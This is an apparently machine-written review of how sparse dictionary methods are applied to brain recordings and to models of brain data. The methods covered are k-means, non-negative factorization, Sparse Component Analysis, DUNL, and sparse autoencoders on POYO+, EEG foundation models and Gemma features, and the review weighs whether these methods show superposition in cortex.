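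Researchers cannot record from an untrained adult brain as a control, but they could easily cluster the pixels of the same images, or the activity of a random network with added noise. Until someone does this, the results show that visual cortex responds similarly to similar images, and that a cluster summarises this better than a single neuron does. They are weaker evidence that the clusters are features the brain learned.

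K-means also handles combinations badly. If a photograph contains a face and a keyboard, its activity vector may lie between the centres of the face and keyboard clusters. K-means has to assign the photograph to one of them or make a new cluster for the combination, whereas a sparse code could use both a face direction and a keyboard direction.

### Components of three visual streams

In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla used a method that allows such combinations. They analysed fMRI data from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, separately for three streams of high-level visual cortex. Researchers associate the ventral stream with recognising objects, the dorsal stream with guiding actions, and the lateral stream with motion and social perception.

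For each stream, they approximated the table of responses as

D ≈ R W

D has one row per image and one column per voxel. R gives the response of each of 20 components to each image, and W gives the weight of each component in each voxel. Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization, the method used here, requires all entries in R and W to be non-negative and assumes that small entries are more likely than large ones. The components are therefore sparse over both images and voxels. The dictionary has far fewer components than the thousands of voxels it describes.

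The algorithm has a random element, so the researchers ran it 50 times and combined the results. They kept the components that were consistent across the four people on 1,000 images that all four had seen. They then looked at the images with the highest and lowest responses for each component, named the component, and collected online ratings of how strongly each image showed the named property. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and each component's responses.

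| Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 0.80 | Implied motion, 0.66 | Implied motion, 0.43 |
| Bodies, 0.70 | Group interactions, 0.45 | Scenes, 0.39 |
| Scenes, 0.63 | Hand actions, 0.45 | |
| Food, 0.60 | Spaces within reach, 0.31 | |
| Text, 0.44 | Scenes, 0.30 | |

The ventral components agree with decades of research on areas selective for faces, places and words, even though the algorithm received no category labels. This is a better test than most dictionaries for language models get, because other methods had already identified these areas. The lateral and dorsal components are new and less certain. A correlation of 0.3 between a component and the property it is named after leaves more than 90% of the component's variance unexplained, and the paper's discussion lists group interactions for the dorsal stream rather than implied motion.

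Consistency between individuals is also a useful check in smaller brains. In *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, researchers fitted factors with sparse weights over cells to whole-brain recordings from fish. Their prior favoured weights near 0 or 1, so that cells would mostly be either in a factor or out of it. They then combined similar factors from different fish and counted how many fish had a positive weight at each location in the brain.

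### Comparing the components with artificial networks

Marvi and colleagues also used the components to compare brains with image models, in a method they call Sparse Component Alignment. As in RSA, each system has a table with an entry for every pair of images, and the score is the correlation between the two tables. But here each entry is the share of the 50 runs in which the same component responds most strongly to both images.

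The Sparse Component Alignment score is designed to be sensitive to rotation. RSA and regression can both give a perfect score to two populations that are rotations of each other, as the toy population showed. Non-negative factorization can distinguish them, because rotating the activity usually makes some of the entries negative. In simulations, the Sparse Component Alignment score fell as Marvi and colleagues rotated the data further, while the RSA score stayed high.

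The next table gives the scores for AlexNet, an image classifier. The other trained networks that they tested showed similar patterns.

| | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, untrained network | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| Regression, trained network | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse Component Alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Regression suggests that AlexNet matches the dorsal stream best. RSA ranks the ventral stream first by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7, and Sparse Component Alignment does so by a factor of three to four, with the other two streams close to the level of an untrained network. Marvi and colleagues conclude that these networks share the ventral stream's axes of tuning (the particular directions its units favour) and that standard metrics miss this. RSA did partly detect it, since it also ranked the ventral stream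 first.

A further result counts against the conclusion. Matching the network's components one to one with the brain's and averaging the correlations revealed only modest similarity for all three streams. If AlexNet and the ventral stream had the same axes of tuning, this comparison should have shown this most directly. The ventral stream's large advantage therefore depends on the step that reduces each image to its dominant component.

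That step records only whether two images share a dominant component, so it discards how strongly each component responds. Suppose that a face component and a body component respond to three images with strengths of (1.0, 0.9), (0.9, 1.0) and (0.1, 0). The first two images produce nearly the same responses but have different dominant components, so their entry is 0. The first and third share the face component as their dominant one, so their entry is 1, even though its response to the first is ten times as strong. Averaging over runs reduces this loss only if the runs disagree.

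Noise may also explain some of the drop outside the ventral stream. Only two dorsal components were consistent across people, and an unreliable table can't correlate well with any other. Comparing one person's dorsal table with another's would show how high a score is possible. The axes belong to voxels, each of which pools many neurons, so the method can't establish how single neurons are tuned.

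### Signals that are active at different times

Sparse Component Analysis separates signals within one population by looking for sparsity over time. Despite the similar name, it has little to do with Sparse Component Alignment. Zimnik, An and colleagues developed it mainly for motor cortex recordings and described it in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, which appeared in *Neuron* in 2026 under another title. Neurons in motor cortex are often active while a monkey plans a reach and again while it moves, with no obvious relation between the two responses.

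The method minimises

L = ‖W(X − XUV)‖² + λ₁·|XU| + λ₂·‖VVᵀ − I‖²

X is the activity, with one row per moment and one column per neuron. The matrix U turns X into a small number of signals called factors, and V rebuilds the neurons' activity from them. W gives quiet periods such as planning as much influence as periods of intense firing. The second term, in which |XU| is the sum of the factors' absolute values, pushes factors towards zero when they aren't needed. The third term is smallest when the directions in V are perpendicular. Each direction must also have length one. Otherwise the fit could reduce the penalty by shrinking the factors and enlarging V to compensate, without making anything sparser.

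The penalty separates signals because it is higher when they are mixed. If two factors are active at different times, each with a value of 1, the penalty is 1 at every moment. Rotating both factors by 45 degrees gives an equally good description of the activity, but both are then active all the time with an absolute value of 0.71, and the penalty rises to 1.41. PCA's criterion does not favor the first description over the second.

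If the signals overlap for too long, the mixture has the lower penalty. Suppose two signals last 100 milliseconds each and overlap for τ milliseconds. If they are kept separate, their total penalty is 200. After the rotation, one factor carries what the signals have in common and the other carries their difference. The second is zero during the overlap, so the total is √2·(200 − τ). This is below 200 once τ exceeds about 58.6, so the method fails when the signals overlap for more than about 58% of their duration. Zimnik and colleagues regard this as acceptable, because it's unclear whether two signals that nearly always occur together should count as separate.

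The toy population from earlier is an extreme case. Its variables *a* and *b* are always +1 or −1, so representing them separately gives a sparsity penalty of 2 per sample. Representing *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* instead gives a penalty of only 1.41, because one of them is always zero. Ignoring the small *ab* term, Sparse Component Analysis would therefore return the two mixtures, even though demixed PCA can easily separate the variables using their labels.

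### Planning, moving and holding still

In the main experiment, monkeys saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal, reached to the target, held their hand there and then returned when they chose. Zimnik and colleagues asked for eight factors and gave the algorithm no information about the timing of the task. Two factors were active during the wait before the outward reach, three during the reach, and two while the hand stayed at the target. One of the planning factors became active again just before the return, and a third planning factor was active only then. For every factor, one stage (planning, moving or holding) accounted for more than 60% of its variance across targets.

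The factors explained almost exactly as much variance as the same number of principal components, so they were clearer with almost no loss of accuracy. To measure how much clearer they were, the researchers fitted another set of factors with a supervised method that was given the timing of each stage. They then tried to reconstruct each unsupervised factor from the supervised factors of a single stage.

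| | Share of variance reconstructed |
|---|---|
| Sparse Component Analysis | 0.93 |
| PCA with the same weighting of moments | 0.79 |
| Random rotation of the principal components | 0.72 |

Demixed PCA didn't separate the stages either. It was given labels for reach direction, so it found components related to direction, each of which mixed planning, moving and holding. A researcher who knew about all three stages could have supplied better labels, but neuroscientists only recently recognised the separate signals for holding a posture.

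Checks by Zimnik and colleagues suggest that the penalty does not cut a single continuous process into pieces that look like stages. When they analysed only the waiting period, during which planning activity is fairly steady, the factors were no more concentrated in time than those from PCA. In an artificial network that produces its output through oscillations, the method recovered the oscillations whole. However, when they removed the third term of the loss and asked for too many factors, the method assigned largely separate sets of factors to the outward and return reaches, although a direct comparison of the two showed considerable overlap. Independent component analysis, which has no preference for perpendicular directions, failed in the same way.

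Other methods that favour sparse factors also separated the stages. On a measure of how concentrated each factor is in one stage, non-negative factorization scored 1.30, the same as Sparse Component Analysis, but explained much less of the variance. PCA followed by a varimax rotation, which turns the components to make their activity sparser, scored 1.12, and independent component analysis scored 1.05. The separation therefore seems to come from sparsity in general rather than from the details of one loss function.

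*Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces* applied the varimax approach to 176 and 192 channels in the motor cortex of two human participants, after reducing the activity to 20 factors. The method produced one component that was active briefly at the start of a grasp and another that was active briefly at the end.

### Reusing the same signals

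Zimnik and colleagues also analysed recordings from monkeys turning a hand pedal for between half a cycle and seven cycles. They again found factors for planning, moving and holding a posture, and also a set that became active about half a second before the monkey stopped. Movements of four and seven cycles used the same sets of factors and differed only in how long the middle set stayed active. An earlier study of the same task, which used single neurons and PCA, had not found these separate groups.

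In another task, monkeys pedalled with the left arm, the right arm or both. Most of the 586 recorded neurons responded to either arm, but the factors fell mainly into a left-arm group and a right-arm group. When the monkey used both arms, both groups were active, along with a few factors that appeared only in that condition. The total variance was lower than the sum of the variances for each arm alone.

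*Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* reports similar reuse in a task with ramps and waves of different speeds. Directions active during slow upward and slow downward ramps became active again in turn during a slow wave. During a wave that kept changing frequency, the directions for faster waves were active instead. To make these comparisons, the researchers had to guess which movements might share directions. They used Sparse Component Analysis partly to avoid guessing and partly to see how each factor develops over time.

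The most independent evidence comes from calcium imaging of eight male *C. elegans* worms during mating. Each recording covered 49 to 54 neurons, and biologists already know what many of these neurons do. The average correlation between a factor and its most closely related behaviour was 0.47, compared with 0.37 for PCA. All six worms that copulated had a copulation factor with large weights on neurons known to be important for copulation. The researchers could also use the weights from one worm to predict the behaviour of another. Researchers can't run a comparable test in cortex, because neurons in two monkeys don't correspond one to one.

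The names of the factors are interpretations. For example, a "posture" factor might reflect feedback from the arm, commands to the muscles or an internal estimate of where the hand is, and Zimnik and colleagues say that only further experiments can tell which. According to Northwestern Medicine's *New Analytic Method Reveals 'Building Blocks' of Brain Activity*, the team is now extending the method to interactions between brain regions.

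Sparse Component Analysis resembles an SAE, but it can't test for superposition. It reduces the number of dimensions, for example from 586 neurons to 50 factors, and its loss penalises overlapping directions, so it would not return a code in superposition even if the brain used one. Zimnik and colleagues don't expect it to be very informative where the brain uses a sparse code of that kind.

They also built a nonlinear version, which uses a small neural network to reconstruct the neurons' activity, and describe it as a sparse autoencoder with added penalties for directions that aren't perpendicular. It found the same kinds of factor in the pedalling data but needed only 10 factors to explain 70% of the variance in held-out data, compared with 40 for the linear version. One reason is that firing rates can't be negative, so many neurons follow a wave with its lower part flattened. Describing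 that shape takes several linear factors but only one nonlinear factor.

### Two signals in one neuron

Methods that look for directions need many units, since the activity of one neuron at one moment is a single number. Deconvolutional unrolled neural learning (DUNL), which *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* introduces, uses the shape of the response over time instead, and it can work on one neuron and one trial. It models the activity as

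y(t) = Σₖ Σₛ hₖ(s)·zₖ(t − s) + noise

Each kernel hₖ is the typical time course of one kind of response. The code zₖ is zero except when such a response begins, and its value then gives the response's strength. Sparsity here means that these responses are rare in time.

Midbrain dopamine neurons are a good test because they appear to carry two signals at once. One reflects salience, or how much an event stands out. The other is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Suppose the kernel for salience, meaning the activity it produces over three moments, is (1, 0.5, 0), and the kernel for the prediction error is (0, 0.5, 1). If both signals have a strength of 1, the response is (1, 1, 1). If salience has a strength of 1.5 and the error 0.5, the response is (1.5, 1, 0.5). A researcher who adds up the spikes after each event gets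 3 in both cases and can't tell the two responses apart, but fitting the two kernels recovers both strengths exactly.

Neither the kernels nor the codes are known beforehand. A standard way to find sparse codes is to start with a guess, compare the reconstruction with the data, adjust the codes to reduce the error, set the small ones to zero, and repeat. "Unrolling" turns each repetition into one layer of a neural network, and training adjusts the kernels that the layers use. The network's weights can therefore be read directly as response shapes, unlike those of most networks fitted to brain data. The Kempner Institute's article about the work, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes the result as a convolutional sparse autoencoder and as a way to disentangle the several concepts that one biological neuron can encode.

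DUNL separated salience from reward prediction error in the dopamine neurons. The researchers also used it to detect events in recordings from the somatosensory thalamus, which relays touch. In addition, they used it to describe how responses vary across the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and across the striatum during unstructured behaviour.

The method should be most useful for studying free behaviour, where events come at irregular times and the neural responses to them overlap. In *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) recorded from dopamine axons in the striatum while a mouse explored objects in a box. They used fibre photometry, which measures the combined fluorescence of many axons. They wanted to find out which signals the different parts of the striatum share and which are specific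 to one part.

If a neuron has one kind of response that arrives later for some events, an early kernel and a late one in varying proportions could describe it quite well, so two kernels do not necessarily mean two signals. The case for two signals is stronger if the strengths of the two codes depend on different things, for example if one depends on how noticeable a cue is and the other on the size of the reward.

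A trace with 1,000 time points and two kernels has about 2,000 coefficients in its code, because either kernel can start at any point. In that sense the dictionary is larger than the data, and only sparsity makes the solution unique. This isn't superposition, because the extra coefficients come from the kernels' possible start times.

### An SAE for recordings

*NLDisco* (Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, 2025), a paper from the NeurIPS workshop Data on the Brain and Mind, presents the closest counterpart to the SAEs used on language models. The idea comes directly from interpretability research. The pipeline trains sparse encoder-decoder models on recorded activity, and the researcher then tries to interpret each hidden unit. A tutorial from the workshop describes the goal as finding latents that correspond to particular behaviours or features of the environment.

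Pouget and colleagues report that the software recovered the true features of a synthetic data set. This can only show that the software works on data like that, and the abstract mentions no result from a real recording. The software is meant to work with different recording methods and experimental designs.

The table compares the five methods.

| Method | Data | Sparse over | More components than units? | Main check |
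|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Macaque IT cortex, human fMRI | Stimuli (one cluster per image) | Number of clusters made no difference in an artificial network | Similarity of top images, transfer between people |
| Factorization for Sparse Component Alignment | Human fMRI | Stimuli and voxels | No, 20 components | Agreement between people, ratings of images |
| Sparse Component Analysis | Monkey motor cortex, worm neurons | Time | No, for example 50 factors for 586 neurons | Known stages of the task, known roles of worm neurons |
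| DUNL | Dopamine neurons, thalamus, piriform cortex, striatum | Time | More codes than time points, but not more features than neurons | Relation of the codes to events |
| NLDisco | Synthetic data | Samples (few latents active at once) | Possible | Known features |

The evidence is strongest for small dictionaries. One reason may be that neural recordings provide little data. An hour of recording in 50-millisecond bins gives 72,000 activity vectors, about 100,000 times fewer than Bricken and colleagues used for their SAEs, and successive vectors are far from independent. A feature present in one in 10,000 vectors would appear about seven times in that hour, too few noisy examples for an SAE to learn the feature's direction reliably. Reach planning happens on every trial, so it provides many more examples.

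Longer recordings would help, as would pooling data across animals, but different animals have different neurons. A model trained on many recordings can map them into a common space, so some researchers apply the SAE to that model's activity. For example, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies an SAE to the internal activity of POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium imaging.

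## What is learned when sparse features are taken from models of brain data?

Applying an SAE to a network trained on recordings, instead of to the recordings themselves, lets researchers pool data from many animals. They can also read every unit in the network, rerun it on the same input, and delete any latent to see how the output changes.

A "digital twin" is a network that takes an image or video as input and predicts how neurons will respond, so researchers can show it millions of images that no animal has seen. *BrainExplore* (2025) supplements measured fMRI responses with predicted ones, then uses PCA, independent component analysis, non-negative factorization and SAEs to look for interpretable patterns. By contrast, a network that predicts stimuli from recordings needs a new recording for every new stimulus.

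Researchers can inspect the whole network, but this gives them only a partial view of the brain. The network is trained only on the neurons that experimenters recorded, and it keeps only as much of their activity as its training rewards.

### A sparse autoencoder inside POYO+

POYO+ predicts what a mouse was seeing or doing from calcium imaging, in which neurons glow more brightly when active. It was trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice in the Allen Brain Observatory, a public dataset. The network compresses a session's activity into a small set of vectors, then combines these with a query that specifies the task, such as identifying which way a pattern is moving. The result is a vector of 64 numbers, from which a final linear layer computes the answer.

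For *Beyond Black Boxes*, researchers at University College London and Georgia Tech trained SAEs on these 64-number vectors. Each SAE had 192 latents and used TopK, which keeps the k most active latents for each vector and sets the rest to zero. With k = 20, the SAE reconstructed the vectors with an R² of 0.885.

The researchers then inserted the SAE just before the final layer. They tested the network on recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice as the animals watched striped patterns (gratings) drift in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies.

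| | Chance | POYO+ | POYO+ with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for direction | 12.5% | about 45% | above 40% |
| Accuracy for temporal frequency | 20% | about 45% | above 40% |
| R² for running speed | – | about 0.57 | about 0.52 |

A loss of up to five percentage points could be as much as 15% of the network's margin over chance for direction and 20% for temporal frequency.

To measure selectivity, the researchers mapped each latent's activity over the 40 combinations of direction and frequency, then calculated the share in which it exceeded a threshold. The median share was 0.4 for SAE latents and 0.9 for the original 64 units. The SAE latents are more selective, but a latent at the median is still active in 16 of the 40 combinations. A latent that responded to one direction at every frequency would cover 5, and one that responded to one frequency in every direction would cover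 8. The typical latent is broader than a detector for a single direction or a single frequency, at least with this threshold.

The method itself also produces part of the improvement. TopK sets 172 of the 192 latents to zero for every vector, so their activity is necessarily sparser than that of ordinary units, which are seldom exactly zero. An SAE with random weights, like the control that Longon and colleagues used, would show how much of the selectivity comes from learning.

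The maps need careful interpretation because the researchers built them from the network's predictions, not from the gratings on the screen. They weighted the predicted probabilities on each trial by the latent's activity, using trials on which the network was fairly confident. A map therefore shows what POYO+ tends to predict when the latent is active. The final layer computes those predictions from the latents, so some agreement between the predictions and the latents is automatic.

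### Deleting latents from POYO+

The researchers next deleted the latents whose maps favoured gratings at 0 degrees. In twelve separately trained SAEs, accuracy for that direction fell substantially, while accuracy for the other seven directions hardly changed. The other directions are a useful control because they rule out general damage to the network. But only one linear layer separates the latents from the answer, so deleting the latents that push the answer towards 0 degrees was almost certain to have this effect.

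The more interesting deletions involved the mouse's genetic line, which POYO+ was not trained to predict. The mice came from 13 lines, called Cre lines, each engineered so that only certain types of neuron glow. A linear classifier could identify the line from the network's activity, and it did especially well for two types of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP. Deleting the latents associated with SST lowered accuracy for SST from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not significantly change accuracy for VIP. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy to latents that carry information about both types.

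The VIP control shows that the SST information is at least partly separate. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because, as in Jiang's deletion experiments, the information may remain elsewhere. Fitting a new classifier to the remaining latents would show how much SST information they contain.

### Sparse concepts in place of word embeddings

In another approach, a network that was never trained on brain data provides numerical features of the words a person hears. A regression, called an encoding model, then predicts each voxel's response from those features. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* explains that each set of features is a hypothesis about what a part of the brain might represent.

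*Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* used word embeddings as features, representing each word by 300 numbers learned from its use in text. The researchers fitted 300 weights for each of 59,421 voxels, using recordings of 19 people listening to stories. Nobody can read a voxel's preferred concepts directly from these nearly 18 million weights.

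*Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) attributes the difficulty to superposition in the embeddings, which lets different combinations of concepts produce the same predictions.

For example, a two-dimensional embedding might represent time as the direction (1, 0), space as (0, 1) and number as (0.71, 0.71). If regression gives a voxel the weights (1, 1), one could describe the voxel as equally tuned to time and space, or as tuned to number with a strength of 1.41. Both descriptions give the same weights, so they predict the same response to every word. More data would help estimate the weights more precisely but would not help to choose between the descriptions.

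Zeng and Gallant's Sparse Concept Encoding Model first turns each embedding into a longer list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, with one entry per learned concept. In the example, a word about number becomes (0, 0, 1) and a word about both time and space becomes (1, 1, 0). Each concept now has its own regression weight, so the two descriptions lead to different predictions. A voxel tuned only to number should not respond to a word about time, while a voxel that fits the other description should.

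This model predicted people's fMRI responses to spoken stories as well as conventional dense models did. It also let Zeng and Gallant separate overlapping cortical maps for time, space and number.

The sparse model predicts voxel responses as accurately as the dense one. If many voxels were tuned to a concept that the dense embedding can't isolate, the sparse model should have predicted them better, although estimating more weights from the same noisy data may have cancelled such a gain. On this evidence, the reason to prefer the sparse model is that people can read it. Its weights are unique only for a given dictionary, and a different dictionary would divide the same voxel's response among different concepts.

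### Contextual features and named questions

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) models brain responses using SAE latents from the language model Gemma-2-2B. These latents depend on context, unlike a conventional word embedding, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. The brain recordings came from eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. For each voxel, the regression selected about 18 latents from some 32,000. It also always included surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words are under the language model.

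The latents from the better of two SAEs predicted brain responses about as well as Gemma's own activity did. They also did better than Zeng and Gallant's dictionary of 1,000 concepts, though the advantage may come from context rather than better concepts.

The latents added a good deal beyond surprisal in voxels that preferred abstract sentences, but nothing significant in voxels that responded most to hard sentences. The same latents recurred across the voxels that preferred abstract sentences. A latent for scenes and locations had a negative weight in 156 of these 160 voxels, and a latent for emotions and relationships had a positive weight in 144.

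A single voxel, however, can still be described in several ways. When Lepori and colleagues repeated the analysis on two separate halves of the sentences, 11 of the 15 most common latents were the same in both. But the two lists for any one voxel shared, on average, only 19% to 24% of their combined latents. Several correlated latents can make similar predictions in a regression, and which of them is chosen depends on the sentences. The group profile is therefore much more reliable than a single voxel's list of concepts.

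Researchers can also choose features that already have names. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* used language models to answer 606 yes-or-no questions about short stretches of stories. A model using 35 of the questions predicted fMRI responses 13.9% better than a much larger word-embedding model, although its predictions had a correlation of only 0.097 with the measured responses. This approach avoids having to interpret latents afterwards, but it can find only properties that someone thought to ask about.

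### Models of brain waves

EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have trained large networks on EEG recordings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) applied TopK SAEs to every layer of three of these networks. They had first fine-tuned all three to distinguish normal from abnormal recordings, using clinical data from 3,036 people. The table gives each network's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random abnormal recording above a random normal one.

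| | SleepFM | REVE | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 22 | 12 |
| Units per layer | 128 | 512 | 200 |
| Original training data (hours) | 585,000 | 60,000 | 2,500 |
| AUROC without an SAE | 0.954 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| Largest drop with an SAE at any layer | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.017 |

The SAEs therefore preserved nearly all the information needed for this one distinction. This is a weak test of the latents, because any accurate reconstruction would preserve that information, whatever the individual latents represent.

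Steering was a harder test. To remove abnormality, for instance, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues ranked the latents by how closely their directions matched the abnormality direction, then set the top-ranked ones to their average values in normal recordings. They measured the effect with two fixed linear probes, one for abnormality and one for a concept that should have been preserved, such as age. They plotted each probe's accuracy against the number of latents changed. The selectivity score was the area between the two curves, minus the same area when latents were changed in random order.

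Steering could selectively change abnormality and age in the second and third layers of SleepFM, and anti-seizure medication in the last layer of LaBraM. In the representative layers of REVE, abnormality was easy to decode, but steering was no more selective than chance. Sex was only weakly decodable in all three networks. In some cases, including age in LaBraM's fourth layer, both probes failed together, which the researchers call a "wrecking-ball" intervention.

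They also trained a small network to turn activity back into a frequency spectrum. Abnormal recordings had too much slow activity and a weak peak in the alpha band, at about 8 to 12 cycles a second. Replacing 164 of the 1,024 latents in SleepFM's second layer with their normal averages made the spectrum match that of normal recordings. A shift toward normal is unsurprising with this method, but it is informative that changing 16% of the latents was enough.

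Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) show in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* how easy it is to misread such latents. They removed the alpha band from EEG recordings and measured the average change in how often each latent was active. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. Across 27 combinations of network, dataset and depth, removing alpha changed how often latents were active by 7.33 times as much as the control on average, which might suggest that the SAEs had found alpha features.

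But EEG has much more power at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the signal itself 3.4 to 8.3 times as much. Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit on each trial until both edits changed the signal equally. The average ratio fell to 1.42, with 19 of the 27 combinations above 1.

One of the networks, DINOv3, was an image model that received the EEG as a picture. Even its latents seemed selective for alpha before the matching. After the matching, its average ratio was 1.02, compared with 1.81 for REVE, so some sensitivity to alpha probably depends on the network. But this difference doesn't identify an alpha latent. In unedited recordings, the latents that had responded most selectively to alpha removal had an average absolute correlation of only 0.143 with alpha power, against 0.101 for comparable latents, and many of the correlations were negative.

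### Where a latent comes from

A latent in a trained network may describe the brain, but it may also come from the network's task. Suppose a network is trained to output the exclusive-or from the flat version of the toy population. It can compute the exclusive-or from *a* and *b*, so its last hidden layer will probably contain a clear direction for it. An SAE could find that direction even though the recorded neurons have no such direction. A network trained to output only *a* does not need to keep *b*, so an SAE could miss a variable that accounts for half of the signal variance in the recordings.

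POYO+ is open to this objection because its SAE comes after the task query and one step before the answer. If the network can decode grating direction at all, one would expect to find latents for it there, no matter how the cortex encodes direction. The same objection applies to abnormality in the EEG networks, because Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues had trained them to detect it.

General-purpose training can also affect which features an SAE finds. Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Aperiodic and low frequency spectral bias in reconstruction based EEG foundation models* that networks trained mainly to reconstruct EEG favour low frequencies and the aperiodic (non-rhythmic) background. If an SAE trained on such a network finds no latent for fast rhythms, the brain may still produce them.

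An "SST latent" in POYO+ is one whose activity helps to identify sessions from the genetic line in which only SST neurons were visible, so it describes the network's state during those sessions. The sessions may also differ in imaging depth, signal quality or the number of neurons recorded, and the latent could be tracking any of these. The researchers kept each session entirely in either the training or the test set of their classifier, so it couldn't succeed by memorising individual sessions, but it could still use differences shared by all the sessions from one line. This is a concern because *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports latents for technical as well as biological signals in models of gene expression.

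A latent can predict brain activity well for an unexpected reason. Two of the latents that Lepori and colleagues found most useful are active only on the first token of a sentence, so their average activity over the sentence depends on how many tokens it contains. All the sentences had the same number of words, but Gemma splits rare words into several tokens, so these averages indirectly measure how rare the words are. The brain doesn't count Gemma's tokens, but it may well respond to rare words, which would explain why these latents predict its activity.

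Brain measurements can also favour certain latents. Lepori and colleagues used an SAE that orders its latents from general to specific, and the first 128 predicted activity in language areas better than the other 30,000 or so combined. These areas may represent general properties of language. But the researchers acknowledge that a voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so specific features could cancel out within it.

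Comparing several networks helps to separate these explanations. The three EEG networks processed recordings from the same patients, but age and abnormality were separable in SleepFM's later layers and entangled in LaBraM's fourth layer. The patients' brains alone therefore can't explain the entanglement.

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared digital twins of mouse visual cortex that were trained on the same recordings with the same objective but had different visual encoders. Visual properties were easier to decode from the twins that predicted neural activity better, and activity in those twins was spread over more dimensions, as it is in the real cortex. Predictive accuracy is therefore some guide to whether a twin's geometry resembles the brain's, although the comparison didn't involve SAE latents.

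### Predictions for new recordings

Defenders of the indirect route can accept all of this and treat latents as hypotheses. A latent can suggest a good experiment even if it doesn't come from the brain, and new recordings can test the prediction.

The POYO+ latents have so far had only a weaker test. Earlier recordings had shown that VIP neurons are strongly tuned to direction, so the researchers predicted that VIP latents would have more and larger negative weights for direction than SST latents. This held in all eight SAEs they examined. But all eight used the same network and the same mice, so the agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on one training run. The negative weights also needn't reflect inhibition by VIP neurons. A negative weight means that a latent's activity is evidence against a direction, which would be true of any latent tuned to a different direction.

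Lepori and colleagues found that latents improved on surprisal least in a middle frontal language area and most in an anterior temporal one. The same pattern appeared in two existing datasets from other participants, who read sentences in one and listened to stories in the other. Many of the most frequently chosen latents were also the same in the story data. These results replicate the finding in independent recordings, though nobody had designed those recordings to test a particular latent.

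The researchers' most specific hypothesis concerns voxels that respond reliably to sentences, but whose responses don't depend on difficulty or abstractness. A group of 32 such voxels had a profile of ten latents related to people, emotions and pronouns. The researchers then looked for the same profile in 1,490 other voxels without using location. In five of the eight participants, 143 of the 178 matching voxels were in a region near the left temporoparietal junction that other studies associate with thinking about other people's minds. Of the 86 voxels that the same latents predicted well but with different signs, only 20 were in that region.

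The location is good evidence because the search did not use it. But the voxels came from the same people hearing the same 200 sentences, and the profile did not appear clearly in the other three participants. Lepori and colleagues suggest designing new sentences to drive chosen groups of voxels, and cite earlier studies that used artificial networks to control neural responses.

No one seems to have published such a test for an SAE latent from a model of brain data. Testing the people-related voxels would require new sentences that differ in whether they mention people but match in surprisal, length in tokens and emotional tone. Testing the SST latents in POYO+ would require recordings from new mice, with imaging depth and the number of neurons matched across genetic lines.

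## Do sparse features found in recordings show that the brain uses superposition?

Sparse dictionaries have produced directions for faces, reach planning and people's emotions, some from neural recordings and some from models of those recordings. Nobody has yet shown that these directions result from superposition, in which the brain represents more features than it has neurons. A population without superposition can produce the same dictionary, and current recordings are too small and noisy to tell the two cases apart.

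### The argument in three steps

The most complete argument for superposition in both brains and artificial networks is the framework that Klindt and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026:

1. A network that learns to classify its inputs represents the features behind those inputs linearly. Its activity therefore follows the sparse coding equation, y = Az.
2. If few features are present at a time, sparse coding can recover each of them from y, even when features outnumber units.
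3. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers use behavioural tests to check whether people can interpret the recovered ones.

The framework's preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the first step with pictures. A vision transformer's activity for an elephant, added to its activity for a pink ball, comes close to its activity for a picture of both. The match was significant over ten such examples, and adding the raw pixels did not produce it. Additivity is good evidence for a linear code, but it doesn't show whether the code uses superposition, because activity would add up equally well if every feature had its own perpendicular direction.

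The first step relies on a theorem about networks that reach the lowest possible classification loss. As acknowledged in the preprint, the theorem assumes as many units as features, in which case superposition is unnecessary.

Zhou and Klindt (2026) partly close this gap in *Complete or Sparse*. In their theory, the number of features matters less than the number of independent weighted sums of features on which the labels depend. Suppose the labels depend on only 200 such sums of 1,000 features. A network with 200 units can then do best with a linear code, and this code is in superposition because the features outnumber the units. With 150 units, the best code is generally nonlinear, so y = Az no longer holds. In simulations with eight sums, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at 2, 4 and 6 units, while both were nearly perfect at 8 and 10.

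The theory therefore allows superposition only when there are fewer units than features but at least as many units as the task has sums. No one knows whether any area of cortex is in that range, or whether learning in the brain is close enough to classification for the theory to apply.

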